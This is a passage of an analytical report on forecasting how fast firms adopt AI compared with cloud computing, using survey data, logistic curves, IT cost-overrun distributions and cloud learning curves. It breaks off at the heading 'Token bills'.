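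Hours of use are a reasonable measure for assistants but a poor one for agents, because an agent that processes claims overnight may do a great deal of work while nobody is actively using it. Counting tokens, the small units of text by which providers bill for language models, would capture that work. Allen suggests that heavy token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might by itself justify much of the current investment in AI. A firm could then use AI intensively in one department and hardly at all elsewhere, and counting the functions that use AI would classify it as a narrow user.

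Official surveys offer only indirect evidence of critical use. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report, on a poster with the same title as the working paper, that production, distribution and sourcing are the functions least likely to use AI. Failures in these functions would stop a factory or a supermarket. But a business function is an imperfect proxy for a critical operation. Software that suggests a production schedule for a manager to approve belongs to the production function but isn't critical. An AI system that handles emergency calls is critical even if a survey classifies it as customer service.

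Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues for counting applications instead of firms, where an application is a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose. A firm can run a purchased chatbot, a system it built itself and a fraud detector at the same time, and a single adoption rate hides the differences between them. The US federal government already keeps an inventory of applications, with 3,611 entries. An application in this sense is close to a workload, so a count of AI applications could be compared with a count of migrated workloads much more directly than the surveys allow.

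### Two changes to the American question

The Census Bureau has changed its AI question twice since late 2025, and both changes affect how to read the series. Until then, it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about "any business function" instead.

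The rate rose from 10% in September, under the old wording, to 17.3% in November, under the new one, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Firms had little time to change what they were doing, so nearly all of the increase comes from the wording. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Most manufacturers that use AI therefore use it for something other than manufacturing. The old question was arguably more useful for a forecaster interested in core operations, because it covered the work that customers pay for.

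Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted both series for firms with at least 250 employees and left a gap where the question changed. About 12% of these firms reported using AI in September 2025 under the old question, and about 30% did by February 2026 under the new one. Joining the two series would make this look like a surge in adoption. The later rise to about 40% in October 2026 is real growth, because the question stayed the same.

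Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because of an executive order issued in September. The Bureau also replaced the question's examples of techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with business uses, such as generative SI for marketing and virtual SI agents for customer service. Respondents may find the new examples easier to recognise, which could raise the reported adoption rate, while the unfamiliar name could lower it.

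So far the effect looks small. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the Census figures by a consultant who sells AI services to hospitals, shows 24.6% of all firms using AI in the last survey under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two under the new one. The two newer figures are slightly below the summer's trend. In health care and social assistance the rate fell three points at the changeover, from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it also fell three points between two surveys in January and February, when the question did not change. Two surveys are too few to rule out a small break in the series, so careful users will mark one at October 2026.

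### Which figures belong side by side

A cloud adoption figure can be compared with an AI adoption figure only if both use the same population of firms, the same method of counting them and the same minimum depth of use.

Eurostat comes closest to meeting this test because it asks about cloud and AI in the same yearly questionnaire. According to Statistics Estonia, which runs the Estonian part, all EU countries survey firms with ten or more employees at the same time and by the same method. In 2025, 52.7% of these firms paid for a cloud service and 20% used AI (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). The two figures are still not fully comparable, because using a free chatbot can make a firm an AI user, but only paid services count as cloud use. The AI question also covers seven technologies, including software that moves machines, and some of these were in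 use long before ChatGPT.

Comparing adoption rates from different surveys can reverse the conclusion. If the executives' 69% is compared with Eurostat's 52.7%, AI seems to have overtaken cloud already. When the same questionnaire covers both, AI is at well under half of cloud's level. The Census Bureau's 18% isn't comparable with the 52.7% either, because more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees and Eurostat doesn't survey firms that small.

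Depth of adoption matters most when forecasting a particular form of AI. An assistant resembles cloud email and office software, which 45% and 38% of EU firms buy. An agent that works inside a claims or payments system resembles cloud ERP or rented computing power, so the cloud figure to start from is about 15%, nearly twenty years after Amazon began renting out servers. The closest AI figure is for use in production, distribution and sourcing, but it comes from an American survey with no minimum firm size, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

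## Adoption curves for cloud and AI

Forecasting the year in which half of all firms will use AI requires knowing the current adoption rate, how fast adoption grows, and the level at which it will stop. Forecasters often estimate the last two by fitting a logistic curve, the usual mathematical form of the S-shaped diffusion curve.

### The logistic curve

On a logistic curve, the adoption rate s in year t is

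s = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share of firms that will ever adopt. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and m is the year in which adoption reaches half of the ceiling. At any moment, adoption grows in proportion to its current level by

growth = r × (1 − s/K)

When hardly any firms have adopted, s/K is close to zero and adoption grows at nearly the full rate r. The growth rate falls to r/2 at half the ceiling and to zero at the ceiling.

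Economists explain the shape of adoption curves in several ways. *Characterizing the Usage Intensity of Public Cloud* (Kannan, LaRiviere and McAfee) mentions that some firms learn about a technology later than others, that its costs and benefits differ between firms, and that competition among suppliers lowers prices as the market grows.

The curve is easier to use with odds than with percentages. The odds are the number of firms that have adopted divided by the number that will but haven't yet, or s/(K − s). On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises by r every year. If the ceiling is 100% and 20% of firms use a technology, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25, and the log-odds are −1.39. At 50% adoption the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. A technology whose log-odds rise by 0.15 a year needs about nine years to get from 20%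 to 50%, and one whose log-odds rise by 0.5 a year needs less than three.

### Fitting a curve to Amazon's early revenue

Kannan and LaRiviere worked at Microsoft, but they used revenue from Amazon's competing cloud service, AWS, to find out which curve cloud was following, because AWS had been on sale longer than Microsoft's Azure. They tried three curves on 14 quarterly figures, starting in early 2014.

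| Curve | Growth per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant, about 12% | 0.034 |
| Logistic | Falls to zero as revenue nears a ceiling | 0.998 |
| Power curve | About 3 divided by the service's age in quarters, with no ceiling | 0.536 |

All three curves fit the revenue figures closely, so the team compared them on quarterly growth, which is noisier and harder to match. The p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the curve were correct. Steady exponential growth fails at the usual threshold of 0.05, and both curves with slowing growth pass. The logistic curve has the higher p-value of those two, but this doesn't make it the more likely one. It only means that the data are consistent with the curve, and 14 figures are too few to rule out many curves.

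The two surviving curves give very different forecasts. The logistic curve put the ceiling for Amazon's cloud revenue at $24 billion to $31 billion a year, which looked sensible at the time because an industry forecast of the whole market for 2020, combined with Amazon's market share, implied about $30 billion. By the end of 2025, AWS was bringing in $142 billion a year, more than four times the top of that range. The power curve, extended to the same quarter with the coefficients that Kannan and colleagues published, gives about $140 billion. Some of that accuracy is luck, since Amazon's 2025 revenue included sales of AI, which the early data could not reflect. Nobody could have chosen the better curve from the 14 figures alone, and the team picked the power curve mainly because it was easier to work with.

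Early data can't reveal a ceiling because, under the growth formula, the ceiling has little effect on growth until adoption has covered a fair part of the distance to it. If two technologies are each used by 2% of firms and have a growth rate of 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 40%, both will stand at about 3.2% a year later. The gap between them will be less than a tenth of a point, which no business survey could detect, even though the first will eventually be two and a half times as widespread as the second.

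Using adoption rates instead of revenue limits how wrong a forecaster can be about the ceiling, because the share of firms using a technology can't pass 100%. Revenue has no obvious limit, since existing customers can buy more.

### Eurostat's two series

Eurostat surveys firms with at least ten employees on their use of cloud and AI. The share paying for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 45.3% in 2023 and 52.7% in 2025, according to EUbusiness. The share using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*.

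Cloud adoption has grown steadily. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of adoption rose by 0.149 a year between 2014 and 2023 and by 0.148 a year between 2023 and 2025. On these figures, adoption was 20% of firms in about 2015 and passed 50% in about 2024.

AI's growth has been much less regular. Its log-odds rose by only 0.03 a year from 2021 to 2023, then by 0.57 in 2024 and 0.47 in 2025. A curve fitted to the 2021 and 2023 figures would have predicted that half of European firms would use AI by about 2111. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, but by 2023 firms had barely begun to report using such tools. Language tools then drove much of the growth. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of firms using AI to analyse text rose by 4.9 points to 11.8%, and the share using it to generate text or speech rose by 3.4 points to 8.8%, according to The Brussels Times. The series therefore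 combines an older technology that had nearly stopped spreading with a newer one that spread fast.

If 20% of firms used AI in 2025 and all firms eventually adopt it, the forecast year in which half of firms use it depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

| Source of the growth rate | Yearly rise in log-odds | Yearly multiplication of the odds | AI reaches half of EU firms |
|---|---|---|---|
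| Cloud, 2014–2025 | 0.15 | 1.16 | About 2034 |
| AI, 2021–2025 | 0.27 | 1.32 | About 2030 |
| AI, 2023–2025 | 0.52 | 1.68 | Late 2027 |

AI adoption has to rise by 1.39 in log-odds, which would take roughly nine, five or three years at annual gains of 0.15, 0.27 or 0.52.

People who say that AI will follow cloud's path are implicitly forecasting 2034. The 2030 date rests on an average of two very different periods, and AI did not grow at 0.27 in any year of the series. The 2027 date uses the most relevant period but the least data, only two years of growth.

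### What a lower ceiling does

Some firms may never use AI, so the ceiling on adoption may be below 100%. The table below shows the curve refitted to AI's figures for 2023 and 2025 under three ceilings.

| Ceiling | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 | AI reaches half of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 77% | Late 2027 |
| 60% | 28% | 54% | Around the start of 2029 |
| 40% | 27% | 39% | Never |

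The forecasts differ by three points for 2026 and by 38 for 2030. One more year of data would do little to distinguish them, because a survey's wording or sample can easily move the result by three points.

The AI figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are almost useless for estimating the ceiling. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so it can pass exactly through three points, and the curve through these three has a ceiling of 37%. If Eurostat had measured 12.9% in 2024 instead of 13.5%, the ceiling would have been 100%.

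Cloud's ceiling should be easier to estimate than AI's, because cloud has an eleven-year record and more than half of firms use it, but the estimate is still sensitive to small changes in the data. The curve through cloud's three figures has a ceiling of 99%, which would fall to 78% if the 2023 figure were one point higher. Other evidence suggests that the ceiling is high. In Finland, 85% of firms used cloud services in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), and 85% of large firms across the EU bought them in 2025.

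Data from the leading countries or industries are probably a better guide to the ceiling on AI adoption than a fitted curve. Statistics Finland also found that 96% of firms in publishing, content production and ICT services and 83% of firms with at least 100 employees used AI. A ceiling of 40% for Europe would require most other firms never to adopt AI while these groups approached full adoption.

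### National figures for 2026

Eurostat released its 2025 figure for AI on 11 December 2025 and will probably publish the EU-wide figure for 2026 around December 2026. Several national statistics offices have already published results from their own parts of the survey.

In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37%, according to the federal statistics office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026). In Denmark, it rose from 42% to 59%, according to Statistics Denmark figures reported in B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). In Latvia, it rose 6.3 points to 18.5%, according to the statistics office's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, 2026). With the Finnish result, that makes four EU countries with comparable figures for both years.

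| Country | AI use, 2025 | AI use, 2026 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 59% | 0.69 |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 0.69 |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 0.51 |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 0.49 |

All four countries grew at least three times as fast as cloud's 0.15 a year. If the EU's growth rate was within the range of these four, between 29% and 33% of its firms used AI in 2026. Growth at cloud's pace would have given about 22%, and at AI's average pace since 2021 about 25%. The EU figure should therefore show fairly quickly whether the 2034 forecast is still worth considering. The four countries are not a representative sample, though, because Denmark and Finland already led the EU in 2025. Poland and Romania, where fewer than one firm in ten used AI that year, could be growing at a different rate.

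Denmark is the most useful case because it is furthest along in AI adoption. The log-odds of adoption there rose by about 0.71 a year from 2023 to 2025 and by 0.69 in the next year, so growth barely slowed as AI passed half of firms. When cloud passed the same point in the EU as a whole, its log-odds rose by only 0.15 a year. The Danish figures make it harder to argue that AI's recent growth comes from early enthusiasts and will soon end.

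In Latvia, the share of firms paying for cloud services rose by 6.1 points in one year, from 44% to 50.1%. The share using AI rose by almost the same number of points in the same year, but from 12%. In log-odds, which account for these different starting levels, AI gained twice as much as cloud, 0.49 against 0.25.

Norway and the Netherlands show faster growth, but their figures don't belong in the table. Norway is outside the EU, and Digi.no's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter* gives its shares only in round numbers. Nearly five in ten Norwegian firms used AI in 2026, up from three in ten, and the yearly gain rose from about ten points to almost 20. In the Netherlands, use rose from 18% to 41%, but Telecompaper's *Dutch business AI use more than doubles to 41% in 2026* (2026) notes that the Dutch figure is provisional and covers firms with as few as two employees, which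 Eurostat leaves out. The share of Dutch firms using AI to generate text rose from 8% to 28%, according to the Statistics Netherlands (CBS) release *AI-gebruik bedrijven ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (2026).

AI adoption has come close to cloud adoption in some places, such as Spain. In the first quarter of 2026, 33.6% of Spanish firms with at least ten employees used AI and 39.4% paid for cloud services, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026). The gap was smaller among service firms, where 38.2% used AI and 41.9% paid for cloud services. In Finland, cloud adoption was still 30 percentage points higher than AI adoption. Eurostat's looser rule for free AI tools applies in both countries, so it can't explain the difference between the two.

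A separate Eurobarometer survey from the autumn found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms in the EU used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers assign tasks or judge performance. Its question was broader, so the figure does not belong on the same chart. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) adds that most users called their use limited and experimental.

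### American firms, large and small

Early US data on cloud adoption weaken the contrast between slow cloud adoption and fast AI adoption. *Cloudy with a chance of disruption*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, covers research by Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri on more than a million American firms. The share using cloud services rose from 0.3% in 2010 to 7% in 2016. The article describes adoption as more than doubling every year, but these figures imply average growth of about 70% a year. Doubling every year would have brought the share to 19% by 2016.

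In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.54 a year, almost exactly AI's pace in Europe since 2023. If cloud had kept that early pace, half of American firms would have used it by about 2021. Europe took until about 2024 to reach half, and its growth between 2014 and 2025 was much slower than the early American rate. The two sources measure different things, since Eurostat already had 17.8% of European firms in the cloud in 2014, when the American figure was below 7%. But the comparison suggests that extrapolating AI's current rate risks overestimating adoption. A logistic curve assumes that log-odds rise at a constant rate, whereas cloud's rise may have slowed with age, as the growth of Amazon's revenue did on the power curve.

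The Danish figures are the best evidence against this worry. Cloud's fast growth in the US came when fewer than one firm in ten used it, while AI use in Denmark has kept growing at 0.69 a year with more than half of firms using it. Denmark is one small, highly digital country, so its figures aren't conclusive, but they cover the stage of the curve that matters most for the forecast.

In the American data, firms with fewer than 25 employees adopted the cloud first, at rates of 10% to 15%. Rates were lowest among firms with about 100 employees and 5% to 10% among those with 500 or more. Bloom and Pierri contrast this with personal computers and e-commerce, which large, established firms adopted first. They think small firms moved quickly because renting spared them the fixed cost of buying machines. Most American firms are small, so these rates are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of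 7%. The sample may contain relatively few of the smallest firms.

AI adoption in America has so far followed the older pattern. Willison averaged the last six Census surveys before the question's name changed in October 2026 and found the following rates.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
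| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The rate is lower among smaller firms, except for a slight rise among the very smallest. The U.S. Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the log-odds of AI use have grown by roughly 0.7 a year since February, the same pace as in Denmark and Finland. For American firms of all sizes, the Census figures imply growth of about 0.5 a year between November 2025 and October 2026.

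Firm size matters about equally for cloud and AI adoption in Europe. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 85% of large firms and 52% of small and medium-sized firms bought cloud services in 2025, while 55% of large firms and 19% of smaller ones used AI. For both technologies, a large firm's odds of use are about five times a smaller firm's. The European cloud figures don't necessarily contradict the American findings, because they describe a mature technology and leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, where much of the early American adoption took place.

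Most firms are small, so a forecast for all firms is mostly a forecast for small ones. On any of the growth rates above, half of the EU's large firms had adopted AI by 2025. A supplier that sells mainly to large companies, or a government interested in where most people work, should expect the firms it cares about to reach the halfway point years before firms as a whole.

### One method for both technologies

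Eurostat asks about cloud and AI in the same survey but applies different conditions to each. *Adoption of Emerging Digital General-purpose Technologies* (2023), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, used the same method for both. It searched listed Australian companies' documents for references to cloud computing and to AI or machine learning, and counted a company's first reference to each technology as the moment of adoption.

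The share of companies mentioning cloud for the first time was steady through much of the 2010s, rose slightly late in the decade and jumped during the pandemic. It soon returned to its earlier level, and the paper treats the jump as a one-off. The pandemic led companies to adopt cloud early but did not speed up adoption among later companies. A forecaster using only 2020 data would have overestimated cloud's growth, and one relying on a single strong year for AI could make the same mistake.

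AI was almost absent from these documents until 2015. Mentions then rose and levelled off at around 3% of companies from 2018, with no jump during the pandemic. A logistic curve fitted to that plateau would have put AI's ceiling very low. Eurostat's figures for 2021 and 2023 also show a plateau, at a higher level, before growth took off in Europe in 2024. Because the two measures are independent, their agreement makes it more likely that adoption of older forms of AI had stalled and that the fast growth since 2023 comes from a new technology. This supports leaving the years before 2023 out of the forecast, as the calculation of the 2027 date does.

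A company can mention a technology without using it, and the paper warns that AI's popularity will make this problem worse. The method also covers only listed companies, and its counts depend on which documents are searched. In 2020, 10% of the Australian companies mentioned cloud across all the paper's sources, but only about 5% did on earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. The American rate from earnings calls was 8%. Ratios between technologies are probably more reliable than levels, and in 2020 about 6% of the Australian companies mentioned AI, more than half the share that mentioned cloud.

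### Asking firms what they expect

Firms could also forecast their own adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms reported using AI and 20% to 23% expected to.

A rough check against later surveys suggests that the firms were slightly too optimistic at first and then too cautious. Firms that answered in December were forecasting to the middle of 2026. On 3 May, with about a month of the six-month forecast period left, actual use was 19.8%, at or below the bottom of the expected range. Firms that answered in the spring were forecasting to the autumn, when use reached 24% to 25%, above the top of the range.

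A simple logistic forecast with Europe's growth rate of 0.52 does about as well. Starting from 17.3% in November 2025, it gives 21% for early May, about a point too high. Starting from 19.8% in May, it gives 24% for early November, almost exactly right. Two windows are far too few to show which forecast is better, and the Census Bureau changed the question's wording just before the second window ended.

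Firms' expectations also follow their current use closely. In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI and about 42% expected to. In finance and insurance the figures were 33.9% and 39%, and in retail 14% and 17%. Expectations had not changed significantly in any of these sectors over the six months. Most firms seem to expect to use AI slightly more than they do now, so their answers are hard to improve on as six-month forecasts but help little in choosing between 2027 and 2034.

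## Cost overruns and the time firms take to learn

A firm that moves a workload to the cloud pays once for the move and then every month for the machines it rents. Either cost can exceed the plan, for example because engineers discover that the payroll program depends on an old database nobody had listed, or because people rent more machines than they need. An expensive move can delay or stop adoption, while a high monthly bill mostly limits how much a firm uses the technology afterwards.

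### Overruns on IT projects

Few firms publish what their cloud migrations cost, so the best evidence comes from IT projects in general. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) compared the budgets and results of 1,471 projects, 92% of them run by public agencies, and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and took almost 70% longer than planned. This implies that the other five-sixths came in about 8% under budget on average, so the worst sixth accounted for the whole average overrun.

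Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, used a larger and more balanced sample. They got records from 29 of the 367 firms they asked, and the rest from American government agencies through freedom-of-information requests. They could calculate the ratio of actual cost to budget for 4,677 projects. The median ratio was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it, but the average was 1.8. The worst case was a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

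Ratios above 2 follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Its density is

p(x) = 0.65 × (x/2)^(−2.3)

where x is the ratio. The share of these projects with a ratio above x is then (x/2)^(−1.3). Every doubling of the ratio cuts the share of projects beyond it to about 41%, however high the ratio already is. Of 100 projects that cost more than twice their budgets, about 41 cost more than four times as much as planned, 12 more than ten times and 5 more than twenty times. In a bell curve the shares would shrink faster and faster, and a project at twenty times its budget would practically never happen.

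This curve allows a rough IT version of Flyvbjerg's table for roads. In the sample, 495 of the 4,677 projects, or about 11%, cost more than twice their budgets, which gives the following figures for an IT project estimated at £100 million.

| Accepted chance of exceeding the budget | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | £100 million |
| 10% | about £210 million |
| 5% | about £360 million |
| 1% | about £1.2 billion |

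At the 50% level, an IT project looks safer than a road, which needs £115 million. At the 10% level, the road needs £145 million, but the IT project needs £210 million.

### Why the average misleads

Hardly any projects have a ratio of actual to budgeted cost close to the average of 1.8. On the fitted curve, the 11% of projects that cost more than double their budgets cost 8.7 times their budgets on average, and they account for about half of the 1.8. The other 89% cost, on average, almost exactly their budgets.

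The average also depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. A single project with a ratio of 280 would add 2.8 to the average of a hundred projects. The average stabilizes slowly as the sample grows, because larger samples tend to contain worse extremes. On this curve, a sample ten times as large should have a worst overrun about six times as large. This may be why the same research group reported an average overrun of 27% in 2011 and 80% in 2022.

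Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that cost overruns on IT projects have no finite average. A power law has a finite average only if its exponent is greater than 2. Their main curve, the formula above, meets this condition with an exponent of 2.3. The exponent fell below 2 when they fitted the curve only to very large overruns, starting anywhere between about 7 and 19 times the budget, so their conclusion depends on a small number of extreme projects. A safer reading is that the average exists but that nobody can estimate it well.

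This weakens the case for letting a large bank with a hundred AI projects budget each one at the 50% level. Savings on some roads can pay for overruns on others because no road in the class costs ten times its budget. On the IT curve, about one project in a hundred costs that much, and small savings on the other ninety-nine may not cover the overrun.

The true distribution of cost overruns is probably worse, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out cancelled projects, and firms that keep good records and agree to share them probably manage projects better than most. Projects can also finish late without going over budget. In *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT, the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

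### Why a few projects go so wrong

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think extreme overruns come from dependencies. When one part of a system runs into trouble, engineers have to change the parts connected to it, and then the parts connected to those.

In 2003 Levi Strauss had incompatible computer systems in many of its countries, and its executives decided to move to a single one with a budget of less than $5 million. Then Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to connect to its own supply-chain software. During the switchover Levi Strauss could not fill orders and closed its three American distribution centres for a week. In 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge against earnings. Much of that was presumably for lost business, which a budget overrun would not include.

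To test the idea, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a project with 300 components. About half had no dependencies, most of the others had a few, one had 25 and another had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by a random amount and passed the same overrun to every component connected to it. The resulting project costs also followed a power law, with an exponent of 2.5. This shows that dependencies could produce such a distribution. It is weak evidence that they do, because the simulated power law begins at nearly 29 times the budget, a level few real projects reach, whereas the real one begins at twice the budget.

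Careful management can limit overruns on a project with many dependencies. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how Emirates Bank was replacing its core banking system when it merged with another bank, which doubled the project's size. The managers refused to change the scope, split the work into separate modules and judged every activity by whether it brought the launch closer. The project finished 18% over budget and 7% behind schedule.

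### McKinsey's survey of cloud migrations

The best-known figures on migration itself come from McKinsey, which also advises companies on moving to the cloud. For *Cloud-migration opportunity*, Balakrishnan, Gnanasambandam and colleagues (2021) surveyed 443 chief information officers and other IT decision-makers. Three-quarters said their migrations had gone over budget, and 38% said theirs were more than three months behind schedule. The average company spent 14% more on migration each year than it had planned.

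Cloud migrations therefore ran over budget more often than IT projects in general, only about half of which did, but apparently by much less. The overruns may look smaller partly because the questionnaire's highest option was "more than 20% over", so companies that overspent by 25% and by 900% would have given the same answer. If McKinsey calculated its 14% from these answers, the figure doesn't reflect the size of the extreme overruns, which matter most. The survey is better evidence that modest overruns are normal than of how large overruns can get.

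It also shows that the most common overrun, at 45% of companies, was on change management, the work of getting staff to adopt new ways of working. Companies also overspent on the outside contractors who carried out the migration (37%) and on "bubble costs" (34%), the cost of running the old and new systems side by side. One pharmaceutical company gave nearly all the work to contractors and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry.

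A different McKinsey survey found a lower rate of overruns. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, 40% of more than 800 executives at manufacturers in Europe and North America said they had exceeded their cloud budgets, and almost half found the cloud more expensive than they had expected. Because McKinsey's two surveys produced figures of 75% and 40%, a forecaster should not rely on either as a base rate.

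### The monthly bill

The overrun figures for IT projects exclude the cost of running a system after delivery. In the cloud, that cost varies with use, and firms often pay for more than they use.

Flexera, a company that sells tools for controlling technology spending, estimates that firms waste 29% of what they spend on rented infrastructure and platforms. The share rose in 2026 after falling for five years, and Flexera blames AI workloads, more complicated pricing and the growing number of services. Flexera did not measure the waste but asked 753 cloud users and managers how much of their own spending they thought was wasted, according to TechInformed's *AI workloads drive estimated cloud waste to 29%*.

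*Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured wasted computing capacity directly. Microsoft employs two of its four authors. The paper used an unnamed cloud provider's records of more than a billion virtual machines, which are slices of a physical server rented by the hour or minute. Nearly 100,000 firms used these machines between 2017 and 2023. For each machine, the researchers checked whether a smaller one could have done the same work, or whether the firm needed one at all.

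Suppose a firm rents three machines:

| Machine | Time | Highest use | Paid for | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cores | 10 hours | 0% | 20 core-hours | 0 |
| 4 cores | 5 hours | 25% | 20 core-hours | 10 |
| 8 cores | 10 hours | 75% | 80 core-hours | 80 |

The firm needed 90 core-hours (a core is a processing unit) and paid for 120, so its efficiency is 75%. It should have switched off the idle machine and replaced the 4-core machine with a 2-core one. Brand and colleagues judge each machine by its peak use over a week, so they don't count a machine as waste if it is quiet at night but busy by day.

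Total computing would fall by 21% if every firm were as efficient as those at the 80th percentile, and by 35% if every firm reached the highest possible efficiency. Flexera's 29% lies between these figures, which makes it more believable, although Flexera's estimate covers more kinds of spending.

This waste has an economic cause. A firm that owns a server has already paid for it, so leaving it idle costs little extra, but a cloud provider charges for every hour a machine is on, even if it is idle. The engineers who start these machines usually don't pay the bill, and the people who pay it can't easily tell which machines are needed. A department may also rent machines without the IT department knowing.

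After allowing for industry, a firm at the 90th percentile uses rented computing 3.5 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. When a machine becomes permanently idle, the more efficient half of firms switch it off the same day in 37% of cases, compared with 18% for the less efficient half. Demand for computing falls by about the same amount at weekends in both groups, but the more efficient firms cut their rented capacity by 75% more.

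Most of the waste looks like a failure to keep track of machines, rather than spare machines kept on purpose in case demand jumps. Brand and colleagues found that swings in demand explain less than 1% of the differences between firms. Efficient firms also don't run out of capacity more often than inefficient ones.

### How long firms took to learn

Firms get better at using the cloud. At any given time, firms with one year of experience are 35% more efficient than beginners, and firms with four years are 52% more efficient. This gap alone doesn't prove that firms learn, because the best firms may have adopted first and the worst may have given up. Brand and colleagues therefore followed firms that started in the middle of 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022 through the same twelve months.

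| Year of cloud use | Gain in efficiency during the year |
|---|---|
| First | 33% |
| Second | 4.1% |
| Third | 1.4% |
| Fourth | None |

A firm that becomes 33% more efficient can do the same work with a quarter less computing. After four years, firms are 44% more efficient than when they began and need about 31% less.

Firms take four years to learn to use the cloud, which is longer than learning took in the earlier studies that Brand and colleagues cite. In those studies, a car plant stopped improving at building a new model after eight weeks, and wartime shipyards stopped after about two years. Brand and colleagues think the cloud takes longer because it affects many parts of a firm at once and forces managers to change how they work.

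The least efficient three-fifths of firms at the start more than doubled their efficiency in the first year, while the other two-fifths hardly changed. The study includes only firms that used the cloud in every month of the period, so the average gain applies to those that stayed. Firms with below-average efficiency were 60% more likely to leave the cloud.

Learning also spread poorly between teams in the same firm. A team new to the cloud was 34% less efficient than the firm's experienced teams and closed about two-thirds of that gap in a year, roughly the same pattern as in new firms. An experienced team trying an unfamiliar type of machine was only 16.5% less efficient with it than with its usual types.

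### The J-curve

Economists call it a J-curve when a firm's results get worse after it adopts a technology and improve only later. The firm pays for new systems, training and reorganisation straight away, but benefits only once staff have changed how they work. Suppose an insurer spends £2 million a year for two years on connecting an AI agent to its claims system, and the agent then saves £1.5 million a year. The insurer recovers its money during the fifth year, but anyone judging the project after two years would call it a failure. The bubble costs in McKinsey's survey are the same kind of early expense.

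Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for a J-curve among large American companies. They extracted every paragraph about AI from the companies' annual reports for 2016 to 2025 and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and finances). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. The combined share was 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 were technology companies.

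Outside the technology sector, companies that were exploring or piloting AI had profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when they reported no AI. Companies with a score of 5 had margins about 13 points higher. Technology companies had no early dip, and their gain was smaller, at about 5 points.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Of the early dips, only the one at the pilot stage was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year. The large gain at a score of 5 stayed significant in that comparison, but it comes from only 19 cases outside the technology sector. The scoring may also produce part of the gain, because a company earns a 5 only if AI is central to its financial performance, and a company whose AI is already profitable is more likely to describe it that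 way in its annual report. Yu and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the higher margins, and they note that profitable companies can better afford AI.

Revenue per employee, by contrast, was about 4% lower at the exploring and pilot stages for companies outside technology, and this dip mostly remained in the stricter comparison. At the highest score, it had returned to its starting level. So far, the data show no productivity gain beyond that recovery.

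The study also doesn't measure how long the dip lasts, because it compares companies by how deeply they use AI, not by how long they have used it. A forecaster can use it to argue that early disappointment is normal, but not to predict when results will improve.

### Token bills

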